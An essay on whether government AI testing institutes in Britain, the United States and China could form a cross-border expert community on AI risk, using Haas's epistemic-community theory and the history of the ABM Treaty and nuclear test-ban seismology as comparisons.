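# Government technical institutes as channels for international AI safety consensus

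## Technical institutes and the theory of how experts influence states

Government technical institutes for artificial intelligence are government or government-linked bodies that test AI systems, measure them, set standards for them or advise officials about them. They usually have no power to regulate. Britain, the United States and China each have at least one. The American and Chinese governments regard each other as rivals in AI, but engineers in both countries work on much the same problem. Two practical questions are whether these engineers can agree on the dangers before the diplomats do, and whether their agreement would change what either government does.

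The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a testing and research body inside the British government. Much of its work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. It concentrates on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards body. It houses the American government's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was called CAISSI by October 2026.

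The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing Chinese institutions. It launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

To agree on the dangers of AI, engineers in different countries would need a common risk framing, meaning a shared view of which dangers count, what causes them, and how to name and rank them. One institute may give priority to the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while another may worry more about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Both could test the same model, get identical results and still advise their governments differently.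 National definitions of AI safety had already diverged by mid-2024, according to Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024). Canada, Britain, the United States and the European Union shared an approach based on rights and democratic values, while China defined risk more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security.

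Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 means unofficial talks between experts who do not represent their governments, such as the March 2024 meeting in Beijing where Western and Chinese scientists discussed "red lines" for AI. Institute staff fit neither category well because they work for the state but speak as technical experts. They can evaluate AI models but cannot decide policy, which is left to officials who lack the expertise to evaluate the models themselves.

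### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

The best-known account of how technical knowledge crosses that gap comes from the American political scientist Peter Haas. He did not coin its central term. The sociologist Burkart Holzner wrote of an "epistemic community" in 1968, as Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, recounts, and scholars of international relations took the idea up in the 1970s. But it was Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, who gave the term the meaning from which most later writers start. An epistemic community is "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose claim to policy-relevant knowledge in that domain carries authority. Its members may come from several disciplines. They share four things:

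1. Principled beliefs, the values that give members a reason to act on the problem at all.
2. Causal beliefs, drawn from their analysis of what produces the problem, which let them trace how a given policy would lead to a given outcome.
3. Notions of validity, meaning criteria, set inside the group, for weighing evidence and accepting or rejecting a claim.
4. A common policy enterprise: a set of practices aimed at a set of problems, in the conviction that human welfare will gain from them.

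To form an epistemic community on this definition, AI testers would need to share more than a profession. They might all believe that people should always be able to correct a machine (a principled belief) and that certain training methods make models deceptive (a causal belief). They would also have to agree on which test results count as proof of deception, and share a policy goal, such as requiring developers to test for it before release.

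Members of a community who share standards of validity may still debate new findings fiercely. In Haas's account, these debates refine the group's ideas and produce a new consensus. Haas was explicit that a community supplies accepted beliefs, which may turn out to be wrong, and that he was more interested in its political influence than in whether its advice was correct.

He told such communities apart from their neighbours by asking which beliefs each kind of group has in common.

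| Group | Shared values on the issue | Shared account of causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Whale biologists advising on catch limits |
| Lobby or social movement | Yes | No | Whaling companies; anti-whaling campaigners |
| Profession or discipline | No | Yes | Economists as a whole |
| Bureaucracy | No | No | An agency defending its mission and budget |

An epistemic community differs from a lobby in how it responds to evidence. If new data undermined the community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas a lobby would carry on. An epistemic community also differs from a profession because its members share a goal. Economists share methods but no common goal, though a subgroup such as the Keynesians, who promoted specific policies based on specific beliefs, could form an epistemic community. A bureaucracy differs from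 both because it works largely to preserve its mission and budget.

By legal form, every institute introduced above falls into the table's last row or close to it. Organisations such as UK AISI and CAICT are therefore not epistemic communities, and neither are international networks of them. Some of their staff may belong to one and may use their posts to advance its ideas, but this has to be established case by case. Researchers often skip that step. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works that cited Haas's essay and found that few checked for the four shared elements. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts who give advice.

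### From uncertainty to policy

Haas's mechanism applies when officials can only partly estimate a problem's consequences, or when their success depends heavily on what other states choose. Conventional theories of international politics assume that a state knows its interests and calculates how to pursue them, but that assumption fails under these conditions. Officials may continue out of habit for a while, and often look for help only after a crisis or shock. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, when newspapers report a discovery that alarms both ministers and the public. Uncertainty also weakens the influence of ordinary power politics, because leaders who do not understand an issue cannot easily tell who their allies on it are or which position will keep them in office.

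Uncertainty leads officials to seek advice on how a physical or social process works and what would happen if they intervened in it. Raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions do not meet this need. The special issue's example was the ozone layer, which is invisible and seven to fifteen miles overhead, so no minister could form an opinion about it without help.

Experts then explain causes and effects, show how the problem is tied to others, and work out the details of possible policies. They may also tell a government where its own interests lie. Here Haas departs furthest from the conventional view, because he argues that a state can develop new goals when its advisers change how it understands the world. Experts also narrow politicians' options by declaring some unworkable, though the politicians still make the choice.

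One-time advice loses its influence, so members of the community next take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their understanding of the problem becomes part of routine work. This changes policy, and the change can spread to other countries as decision makers influence their foreign counterparts and experts in several countries press the same case on their own governments at the same time. National communities that began separately can merge over time through conferences, journals and joint research. Haas thought transnational communities had stronger and longer-lasting influence than national ones.

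Expert influence tends to come early. Cross gives the example of trade in services. Governments had not discussed services as a form of trade until a group of specialists persuaded them, despite a strong habit of protection, to include services in the world trade negotiations. Once governments accepted the idea, the specialists' influence waned. Other findings Cross collects suggest that experts persuade best when an issue is new or complex, when they can reach all the top decision makers they need, and when respected numbers are available. They also do better with natural systems than with social ones, and when their aims fit the norms of existing institutions. AI institutes meet some of these conditions, since the subject is new and evaluations produce numbers. But the danger a model poses depends partly on who uses it and how, so it is as much a social problem as a technical one. The testers'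 aims may also fit poorly with those of a government that wants to win a technological race.

Experts can agree and persuade their governments without producing cooperation. Haas cites the international effort to stabilise commodity prices, which collapsed after new knowledge convinced the parties that cooperation would bring no joint gains. Similarly, if American and Chinese engineers agreed that some AI capability would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, their consensus might speed up the race to develop it. Shared causal beliefs lead rivals to cooperate only when those beliefs imply that each side is better off if both hold back.

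### The Mediterranean plan

Haas based the theory largely on one case. In the mid-1970s, the states around the Mediterranean negotiated the Mediterranean Action Plan, a joint effort under the United Nations Environment Programme to control the sea's growing pollution. Rivals took part from early on, including Israel and several Arab states, and Greece and Turkey.

Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, argued that governments complied with the plan because it empowered a group of experts, mostly ecologists by outlook, who then turned their governments toward new objectives. As the ecologists gained posts in their ministries, their governments moved toward stronger pollution control. National policies converged because this happened in several countries and the experts worked as a coalition across borders. Other natural scientists allied with the ecologists on research, but accepted only some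 of their causal beliefs and did not share all of their values.

In Haas's account of compliance, governments had already reached an agreement when the ecologists gained much of their leverage. The agreement probably had little substance at first, and the experts strengthened it. A technical community may therefore need a diplomatic opening before it can grow, at least where the states involved distrust each other.

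Later scholars have been cautious about how much the case proves. Dunlop calls it an extreme example, useful for showing the maximum influence that experts can have but misleading as a standard for judging ordinary cases. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, distinguished the plan's creation from its later operation. The theory attributes the plan's creation largely to scientists, but they considered its ability to explain the plan's operation a hypothesis that still needed testing. Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer, looking back forty years after cooperation began, judged the concept still highly relevant but complained that scholars had too often studied expert communities and regional environmental politics separately. Policies can also converge without the sea becoming cleaner.

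The Mediterranean case is also an imperfect guide to AI because the United States and China compete over AI itself. Israel and Syria had deep quarrels, but not about sewage, and neither stood to gain a military edge by polluting more than the other. The case shows that rivals can cooperate through experts on a matter peripheral to their rivalry, but it doesn't show whether they can do so on a matter central to it. Nuclear weapons are a harder test because rival states did compete over them.

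### Objections to the theory

Critics have long suspected that governments pick the experts who suit them. Dunlop describes "governmental" expert communities, whose members politicians select to justify a decision already taken or to calm debate over an emotive one. One example is the committee of monetary experts under Jacques Delors that helped prepare Europe's single currency. European leaders had settled on the goal and wanted specialists to work out how to reach it. Dunlop's own research on growth hormones in cattle and on rbST, a biotechnology product that raises milk yields, is more troubling for AI. Expert communities in Europe and the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and governments on each side used their own experts to justify divergent policies. In South Africa, two expert camps formed around incompatible accounts of AIDS. Dunlop also reports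 a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, which found that their policy preferences varied with their country and their place on the left-right spectrum.

Haas anticipated part of this. He accepted that leaders consult experts to legitimise a policy or to spread the blame if it fails, but argued that experts brought in for political reasons may still move policy toward goals that nobody in office had planned. Dunlop's hormone research offers some support for this. European Commission officials and their experts both began working together for calculated reasons, but over time the officials absorbed the experts' way of thinking. So a government that hires convenient experts may end up persuaded by them. Neither writer shows that this happens often, and the hormone case ended with two blocs further apart, each sincerely convinced by its own scientists. Two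 AI institutes could diverge in the same way.

Other critics accept that experts are sincere but doubt that their knowledge decides the outcome. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, complained in the same special issue that the theory contained practically no account of bargaining, which is how epistemic communities ultimately exercise their influence. He proposed treating an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" that tries to grow into a winning coalition. On this view, believers alter the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

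Suppose two governments each expect a mutual rule on testing AI models to lose them 5 units through slower development and spare them 3 units of harm. Neither will sign. If experts convince both that the harm is nearer 9 units, each would gain 4 by signing, which creates a zone of agreement. The experts' account does not determine which government must open its laboratories first or who pays for inspections. The stronger government can shift these burdens onto the weaker one until it gains almost nothing, and the deal will still hold.

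Sebenius did not reject the theory, and he credited it with taking perception and learning seriously. His criticism and Haas's mechanism fit together reasonably well if they describe different stages. Experts shape what governments think they stand to gain or lose, and power then shapes how governments divide it. Haas himself conceded that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow expert networks. He also concluded from another study in the special issue, on the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, that expert agreement had been possible only in areas away from "the political whirl". AI policy between the United States and China is about as far from such an area as an issue can get.

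The political scientist David Toke made a related argument about domestic politics, saying that Haas gave experts too much credit and interest groups and social movements too little. In *Epistemic Communities*, an early reply to Toke, Dunlop agreed that the theory handles relations with other groups awkwardly, but denied that Haas had ever ranked experts or their knowledge above all others. The difficulty is considerable for AI, because the companies that build frontier models both lobby and know more about those models than most governments do.

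The objection most relevant to technical institutes is that experts inside a government serve the government. An engineer at NIST or CAICT has a superior, a budget and perhaps a security clearance to lose. Cross nevertheless argues that officials can be full members of an epistemic community. In her view, a community's strength comes from professionalism and internal cohesion, meaning common training, personal ties and standards that members enforce on one another. Whether the state pays their salaries is secondary, and she says governments and expert communities often benefit each other. She offers the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for comparative research to test.

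Haas gave examples of experts who did not yield to pressure from their employers. Atmospheric scientists working for industry stood by their findings on the ozone layer even though the findings hurt their company's immediate interests. C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. Haas also mentioned a contrary case, which he classed as pathological, in which the Soviet Union came under the influence of Trofim Lysenko, whose evolutionary doctrine joined political norms to scientific work. These few cases cannot establish how a typical institute will behave, but they suggest that much depends on whether experts can publicly contradict their employers and still have a career. Chatham House argued for talks led by scientists but warned that policymakers can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" supposedly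 independent experts.

### The theory applied to AI

Most work that applies the theory to AI concerns the AI safety movement, which is older than the institutes and lies mostly outside government. Research on the movement's epistemic culture, or how it produces knowledge and decides what to trust, describes a community with firm values and methods of its own. The movement draws on effective altruism, which aims to do the most good with the resources available, on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, and on the study of risks to humanity's survival. Four kinds of activity hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, technical research papers, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. For example, a student recruited through a campus group may read the forums, take a job at an AI company, and keep following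 the forums' research there.

The AI safety community clearly shares principled beliefs and a policy enterprise, and it has placed members in industry, universities and policy organisations. Its members' close ties give outsiders reason for doubt, because a group that trains, funds and reviews its own members may mistake agreement for evidence. The community also competes with AI ethics researchers, who give priority to harms that AI systems already cause, and observers often cast the two camps as opponents. An institute that recruits heavily from one camp adopts its framing of risk as well as gaining its skills.

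In *Existential Risk*, a William & Mary thesis, Kalish (2025) studied the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 to find out why this movement had failed to gain lasting influence on policy in either country. He found that the safety community had acquired many attributes of an epistemic community, but that great-power competition limited its effect. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate followed, and the United States returned to treating AI as a strategic asset to deploy. The Chinese state backed principles of AI ethics and gave experts a role in its institutions, but its policy put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that states can sideline even a robust expert community when its agenda conflicts with their ideas of power and technological dominance.

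Kalish's finding is the strongest direct evidence so far against an optimistic reading of Haas, and it agrees with what Sebenius and Haas himself said about power. However, Kalish studied a movement that wanted to change policy, and government testers with a narrower brief might provoke less resistance. The period he studied also ended before CnAISDA existed. Finally, a change in the political mood in the United States could have reduced the movement's influence there even without a Chinese competitor.

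### Five questions for each case

Haas advised researchers to measure expert influence by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and by examining policy before, during and after its activity. AI institutes are too few and too young for such a rigorous comparison. A workable substitute is to ask the same five questions about every case, from nuclear arms control to the latest AI talks.

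1. Do the experts on both sides share causal beliefs? Agreement on a list of dangers is not enough. Two institutes may both list loss of control while one traces it to the way developers train models and the other to careless use, and they will then recommend different remedies. Dunlop reads Haas as holding that a community cannot function as an authoritative adviser without shared causal beliefs and shared standards of validity, which is why the first two questions concern them.

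2. Do they share a way to settle disputes? Joint tests of a single model would count, and so would agreed rules for grading evidence. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus on it. He argued that AI policy had many sources of evidence and a few young efforts at synthesis, but no genuine mechanism for consensus. He wrote before the United Nations formed its scientific panel on AI. An institute's test report is evidence in his sense, and a hundred such reports from two countries do not add up to a finding that both accept.

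3. Are both rivals in the room? Experts who meet only their allies' experts can bring only allies closer together. Presence also comes in degrees, from an observer's chair to a hand in writing the text.

4. Can the experts reach those who decide? In the Mediterranean they did so by holding posts in the ministries. A testing body several layers below a minister may know a great deal and change nothing, while one whose reports go straight to the people negotiating may matter even if it is small.

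5. Can they publish unwelcome findings? Closeness to power, which helps with the previous question, can hurt here, because a ministry that promotes its national AI industry has reasons to hold back a bad test result. A rival's engineers will notice. They have little cause to trust an institute that has never embarrassed its own government or that government's favoured companies, and a good deal more to trust one that has.

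## How scientists shaped two nuclear agreements

Scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union helped shape two agreements to limit nuclear weapons, even though these weapons were central to the two countries' rivalry. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, grew partly out of a theory that American strategists developed and then pressed on Soviet experts. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and relies on a monitoring system that government seismologists spent twenty years designing and trying out.

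### Why a defence can be dangerous

Around 1960, strategists and scientists at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, developed the argument that missile defences, which destroy incoming warheads, could make war more likely. They started from deterrence, the idea that neither side will attack if it expects the other to have enough weapons left to destroy it in return.

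Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a defence able to stop 100. If the other side launches everything, 900 warheads get through. But if the defended side strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, it can stop all 100 that remain. A modest defence is therefore much more useful to a side that strikes first than to one that is attacked by surprise. This gives the undefended side a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its weapons, and to build more of them in quieter times. If an extra warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, the defending side also spends more without becoming safer.

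Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, an essay in the special issue that Haas introduced, credited these thinkers with a key role in creating the practice of nuclear arms control. He describes them as an American epistemic community of several factions, united mainly by common rivals. No two states had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience what one would be like or how to prevent it. They took their expectations from abstract models, which gave unusual influence to the people who could build them. Members of the community first won over their own government, which then took their ideas into negotiations with Moscow, whereas the Mediterranean ecologists had worked as a coalition across borders.

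The American experts reached the people who decided. President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to discuss missile defence in January 1967. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists among those present Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, the military chiefs, and the four men who had served as presidential science adviser since Eisenhower created the post, James Killian, George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and Donald Hornig. The physicist Herbert York, who was also there, later wrote that the scientists advised against trying to defend the country from a Soviet attack. Their colleagues Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin publicly set out the weaknesses of missile defence in *Scientific American* in 1968, and several physicists testified against it in the Senate the following year.

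### Persuading the Soviet side

Soviet scientists heard the argument mainly through the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name. These meetings of scientists from East and West were an early form of Track 2. At a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence. Most of the Soviet participants were unconvinced. A smaller American–Soviet group continued the discussion under Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet members needed their government's permission to attend and could speak less freely than the Americans, but they reported to their government afterwards, so the arguments they heard could reach the Kremlin.

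For some years it had little visible effect there. In June 1967 Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro in New Jersey, and had McNamara explain over lunch why the two countries should limit missile defences. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused". Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* summarises the exchange. Kosygin denied that defences were the cause of the problem and blamed the growth of offensive weapons "beyond reason". He asked what mankind could gain from banning defences alone. McNamara replied that he wanted to limit both kinds of weapon. That afternoon Kosygin was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, which Kosygin thought was a commercial approach. Two days later he said that the wars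 in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

The British Foreign Secretary had already raised the dangers of missile defence with Kosygin in London that February, according to a British record in the National Security Archive. The Soviet government was also less united than Kosygin's answers suggested. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told an American official that Moscow had debated the question at length, according to another document in the archive. Dobrynin thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara make his presentation at Glassboro. He also complained that opponents of an agreement, whom the American took to be the Soviet military, could raise technical arguments that no diplomat could dispute. Soviet officials who favoured a deal therefore needed civilian scientists who could answer the generals, and the Pugwash veterans were among the few available.

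The Soviet position then changed quickly. Moscow agreed to talks in 1968, and they opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, recorded that the Soviet side read a prepared statement accepting the logic of deterrence, that a country struck first could still retaliate with crushing force, so starting a war would be suicide. In May 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty. It allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty's preamble states that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war, which is almost exactly what the strategists had argued.

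### Theory, cost and bargaining

This sequence fits Adler's account, but a simpler explanation is that neither side wanted the missile defences it gave up, because they were too expensive and did not work. Radars could not reliably tell warheads from decoys, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could blind them. The Soviet Union had built only a small system around Moscow and had slowed its construction.

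Cost partly explains the outcome, but a government can cancel a bad weapons programme on its own. It needs a treaty only if it worries about what its rival might build. The treaty also banned the development of defences based at sea, in the air and in space, which neither side possessed. A government that feared an upset to deterrence needed such a clause, even though it wasn't necessary for saving money. Cost and theory are hard to separate, however, because the cost of defence relative to offence was one of the strategists' own arguments.

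Bargaining is a stronger rival explanation. In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced a limited American defence against Chinese missiles. Richard Nixon replaced it in 1969 with a plan to protect missile silos, which survived a 50–50 Senate vote. Soviet leaders now faced a real programme in a field where they feared American technology. By 1971 the two governments had nearly swapped the positions they took at Glassboro. Moscow wanted an agreement on defences alone, and Washington refused one without limits on offensive missiles. Each government gave priority to limiting the weapons in which it feared the other's lead. Sebenius, who faulted the theory of epistemic communities for neglecting bargaining, would have expected this.

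Later Soviet conduct also casts doubt on how far the theory had persuaded the leadership. Moscow kept and modernised its defence of the capital, as the treaty allowed. In the early 1980s it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet government admitted in 1989 had broken the treaty. Officials fully convinced that defences were dangerous would have had less reason to do either. Most likely, the experts' theory shaped the treaty's design and made a ban on defences thinkable, but Moscow signed because of the American programme. Adler's evidence is stronger for the experts' influence on the design than for the claim that they caused the agreement.

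The treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of American withdrawal, which took effect in June 2002. Bush argued that the main danger now came from terrorists and from hostile states with few missiles, against which a limited defence made sense. Nobody had refuted the 1960 theory of how two superpowers deter each other, but American leaders were now planning for different enemies, and an agreement built on that theory had little to offer against them.

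### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Unlike strategists, who could not test their theory without fighting a war, seismologists could record what they studied. An underground explosion deep enough to trap its radioactive debris still shakes the earth, and a CIA paper, *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, described seismic waves as the only way to initially detect such a test.

The fastest of these waves is the P-wave, which travels through the earth's interior much as sound travels through air. If several stations record when it arrives, seismologists can calculate where it started. The method available in 1958 for telling whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused it was called "first motion". An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing in some directions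 and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. The method works only where the start of the wave stands out from the background trembling of the earth, which it often doesn't when the event is small.

Seismologists later found better ways to tell explosions from earthquakes. Most earthquakes happen under the sea or many kilometres down, where nobody could place a bomb. An earthquake also slips over a large area and takes longer than an explosion, so it sends much stronger slow waves along the earth's surface than a bomb with an equally strong P-wave. Seismologists can therefore measure an event's size once from each kind of wave and compare the results. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, judged that by the late 1960s such advances had brought monitoring up to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

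### The agreement of 1958

Few of these methods existed when the two governments first asked scientists for help. The United States wanted a monitoring system before any test ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts, calling such studies "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a test ban was a political matter but then agreed to the meeting. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets thought Eisenhower meant that a treaty would follow the meeting, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

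The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958, with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada facing colleagues from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, whereas the US State Department sent three junior observers. They had measurements from a single fully contained underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

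Politics also affected how those measurements were reported. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the test programme and wanted to continue it, first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no further than 400 kilometres away. This understated how easily others could detect a test. Knowledgeable scientists who were free to contradict the agency protested, and it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. That recording was weak evidence for the new figure, since it showed many signals of similar size on the same day.

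The delegates agreed fairly easily about tests in the air and under water. For tests underground, the Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world and said existing earthquake stations would be good enough. Western experts answered that a government could reverse the recorded direction of first motion by switching a few wires, so no government could be left to run the stations on its own territory. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take some 650 stations. Yevgeny Fedorov, the head of the Soviet delegation, called that unacceptable. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted his plan and reported that a "workable and effective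 control system" was technically feasible.

The experts left open who would inspect events that the system could not identify. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would look like explosions of about five kilotons. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, converts this to two to eight suspected violations a month. Western governments wanted each one inspected. The Soviet government wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

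### How new data broke it

In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series, which included seven underground explosions. Five gave useful seismic signals. James Fisk, the head of the American delegation in Geneva, thought these signals much more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The new signals indicated that small explosions were harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. The American government presented the results in January 1959. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider them, but in November the Soviet government sent its scientists back to Geneva.

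Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* recounts how the Soviet experts attacked the American seismometer, the Benioff, because it did not exactly match the type agreed in 1958. The Americans replied that no existing instrument did. No scientist on either side agreed with the other side's experts about the Benioff.

The delegations also drew different formulas from the same explosions. Seismic magnitude (*M*) is a logarithmic scale, on which one extra unit means a signal ten times as large. The American seismologist Carl Romney related it to an explosion's yield in kilotons (*Y*) by *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviet side left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and arrived at *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. The two formulas give these magnitudes:

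| Yield | American formula | Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |

The formulas nearly agree for a bomb a little larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima. They differ for small explosions, where a difference of half a magnitude changes the number of earthquakes a test could be mistaken for. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. American seismologists now raised the estimate to 25,000, and the Soviet side finally lowered it to 3,000.

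The most bitter dispute was over "decoupling". Scientists at RAND had calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker, which would conceal even a 300-kiloton explosion. Soviet experts replied that a cavity would have no effect, or might even strengthen the signal. Bethe defended the theory even though he favoured a test ban and the theory made one less likely. He is the clearest example in Barth's account of a scientist who followed the evidence when it conflicted with his political wishes.

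The delegates in Geneva agreed on the laws of physics but disagreed about which instruments and readings to trust, and on that question they followed their governments. Senior American officials had written their delegation's instructions only days before the meeting, and Fedorov had come to protect the 1958 report as the foundation of a treaty. By Haas's test, the delegates shared many causal beliefs but had no common standard of validity that held once the stakes rose. Richards and Zavales also trace part of the trouble to the question governments gave the scientists. An expert can say what share of small explosions a network would identify, but whether that share is acceptable is a political judgment.

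The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 therefore banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. Over the next three decades governments set off more than 1,500 nuclear explosions underground. Seismologists learned from these that they had been too pessimistic, and Richards and Zavales concluded that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than the United States demanded in 1963. Later evidence supported the Soviets' conclusion more than their arguments for it. In 1966 American scientists set off a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that the cavity weakened the signal roughly seventyfold. This reduction was far smaller than RAND's maximum, but it proved that decoupling was real.

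### The Group of Scientific Experts

The seismologists got a second chance in July 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal and set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Governments appointed its members, most of them seismologists, and American and Soviet scientists both took part. In most respects it resembled a technical institute more than a Pugwash meeting. Its task was to work out how countries could exchange and analyse seismic data, and unlike the conferences of 1958 and 1959, it was not asked whether a test ban would be safe. It had long mandates and chose its own leaders, and no test-ban treaty depended on its next report. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) records that by August 1991 the group had met for its thirty-second formal session, under the Swedish seismologist Ola Dahlman.

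The group tested its designs in three international trials:

| Trial | Dates | Participants | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October–December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Mostly figures read from recordings, such as arrival times |
| Second | April–June 1991 (main phase) | 34 countries, 60 stations | Figures and full recordings, sent to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
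| Third | From January 1995 | Several dozen countries; a core of primary stations and a larger auxiliary network | Continuous recordings, sent to one centre near Washington |

The last column shows how the group dealt with the quarrel of 1959. Console (2025) notes in *The GSE Story* that the 1984 trial relied mainly on figures that each country's analysts had taken from their recordings. Foreign scientists had to trust those readings. With the full recording, any country's experts could make the readings themselves and check whether a colleague had left something out. The Soviet government proposed exchanging such recordings in 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. As in the Mediterranean, the experts could go further once politicians gave them the opportunity.

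The group had no test-ban negotiation to serve until 1994. The CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force, credits it with keeping the idea of a ban alive when governments lacked the will to pursue one. The CTBTO may be biased towards its own founders, but the continuity of the design supports its claim. In January 1996, while diplomats were still drafting the treaty, Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, presented the lessons of the third trial at an American conference on monitoring the ban. The treaty's seismic network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, an arrangement much like the trial's, and the permanent data centre in Vienna was modelled on the one near Washington. The designers of the treaty's other three networks, which detect sound in the air, sound in the oceans and radioactive particles in the air, followed the seismic model.

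### Measuring at each other's test sites

In the 1980s Washington and Moscow were also arguing about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty was stuck in the US Senate amid charges of Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. Much of the argument was about how rock at the test sites affected seismic measurements. The ground beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the hard, old rock around Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. Analysts who applied a formula fitted to Nevada therefore overestimated the size of Soviet tests, and a legal explosion could look like a violation.

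The best remedy was to measure on the spot, and a private group did so first. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near both countries' test sites. American seismologists set up their first station near Semipalatinsk that July, during a Soviet pause in testing. Their recordings of earthquakes and background noise showed how well seismic waves travelled through the region. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, officials had the Americans switch off their instruments during each explosion. The project still showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments near its most secret sites, which Western governments had long doubted. It also created a diplomatic problem for Washington, and the book *Listening for the bomb* covers the American government's response.

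The governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. Besides seismometers, they used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed indicates the size, or yield, of the explosion. Each side now had both seismic signals and an independent measure of yield from the other's explosion, which provided the calibration missing from earlier arguments.

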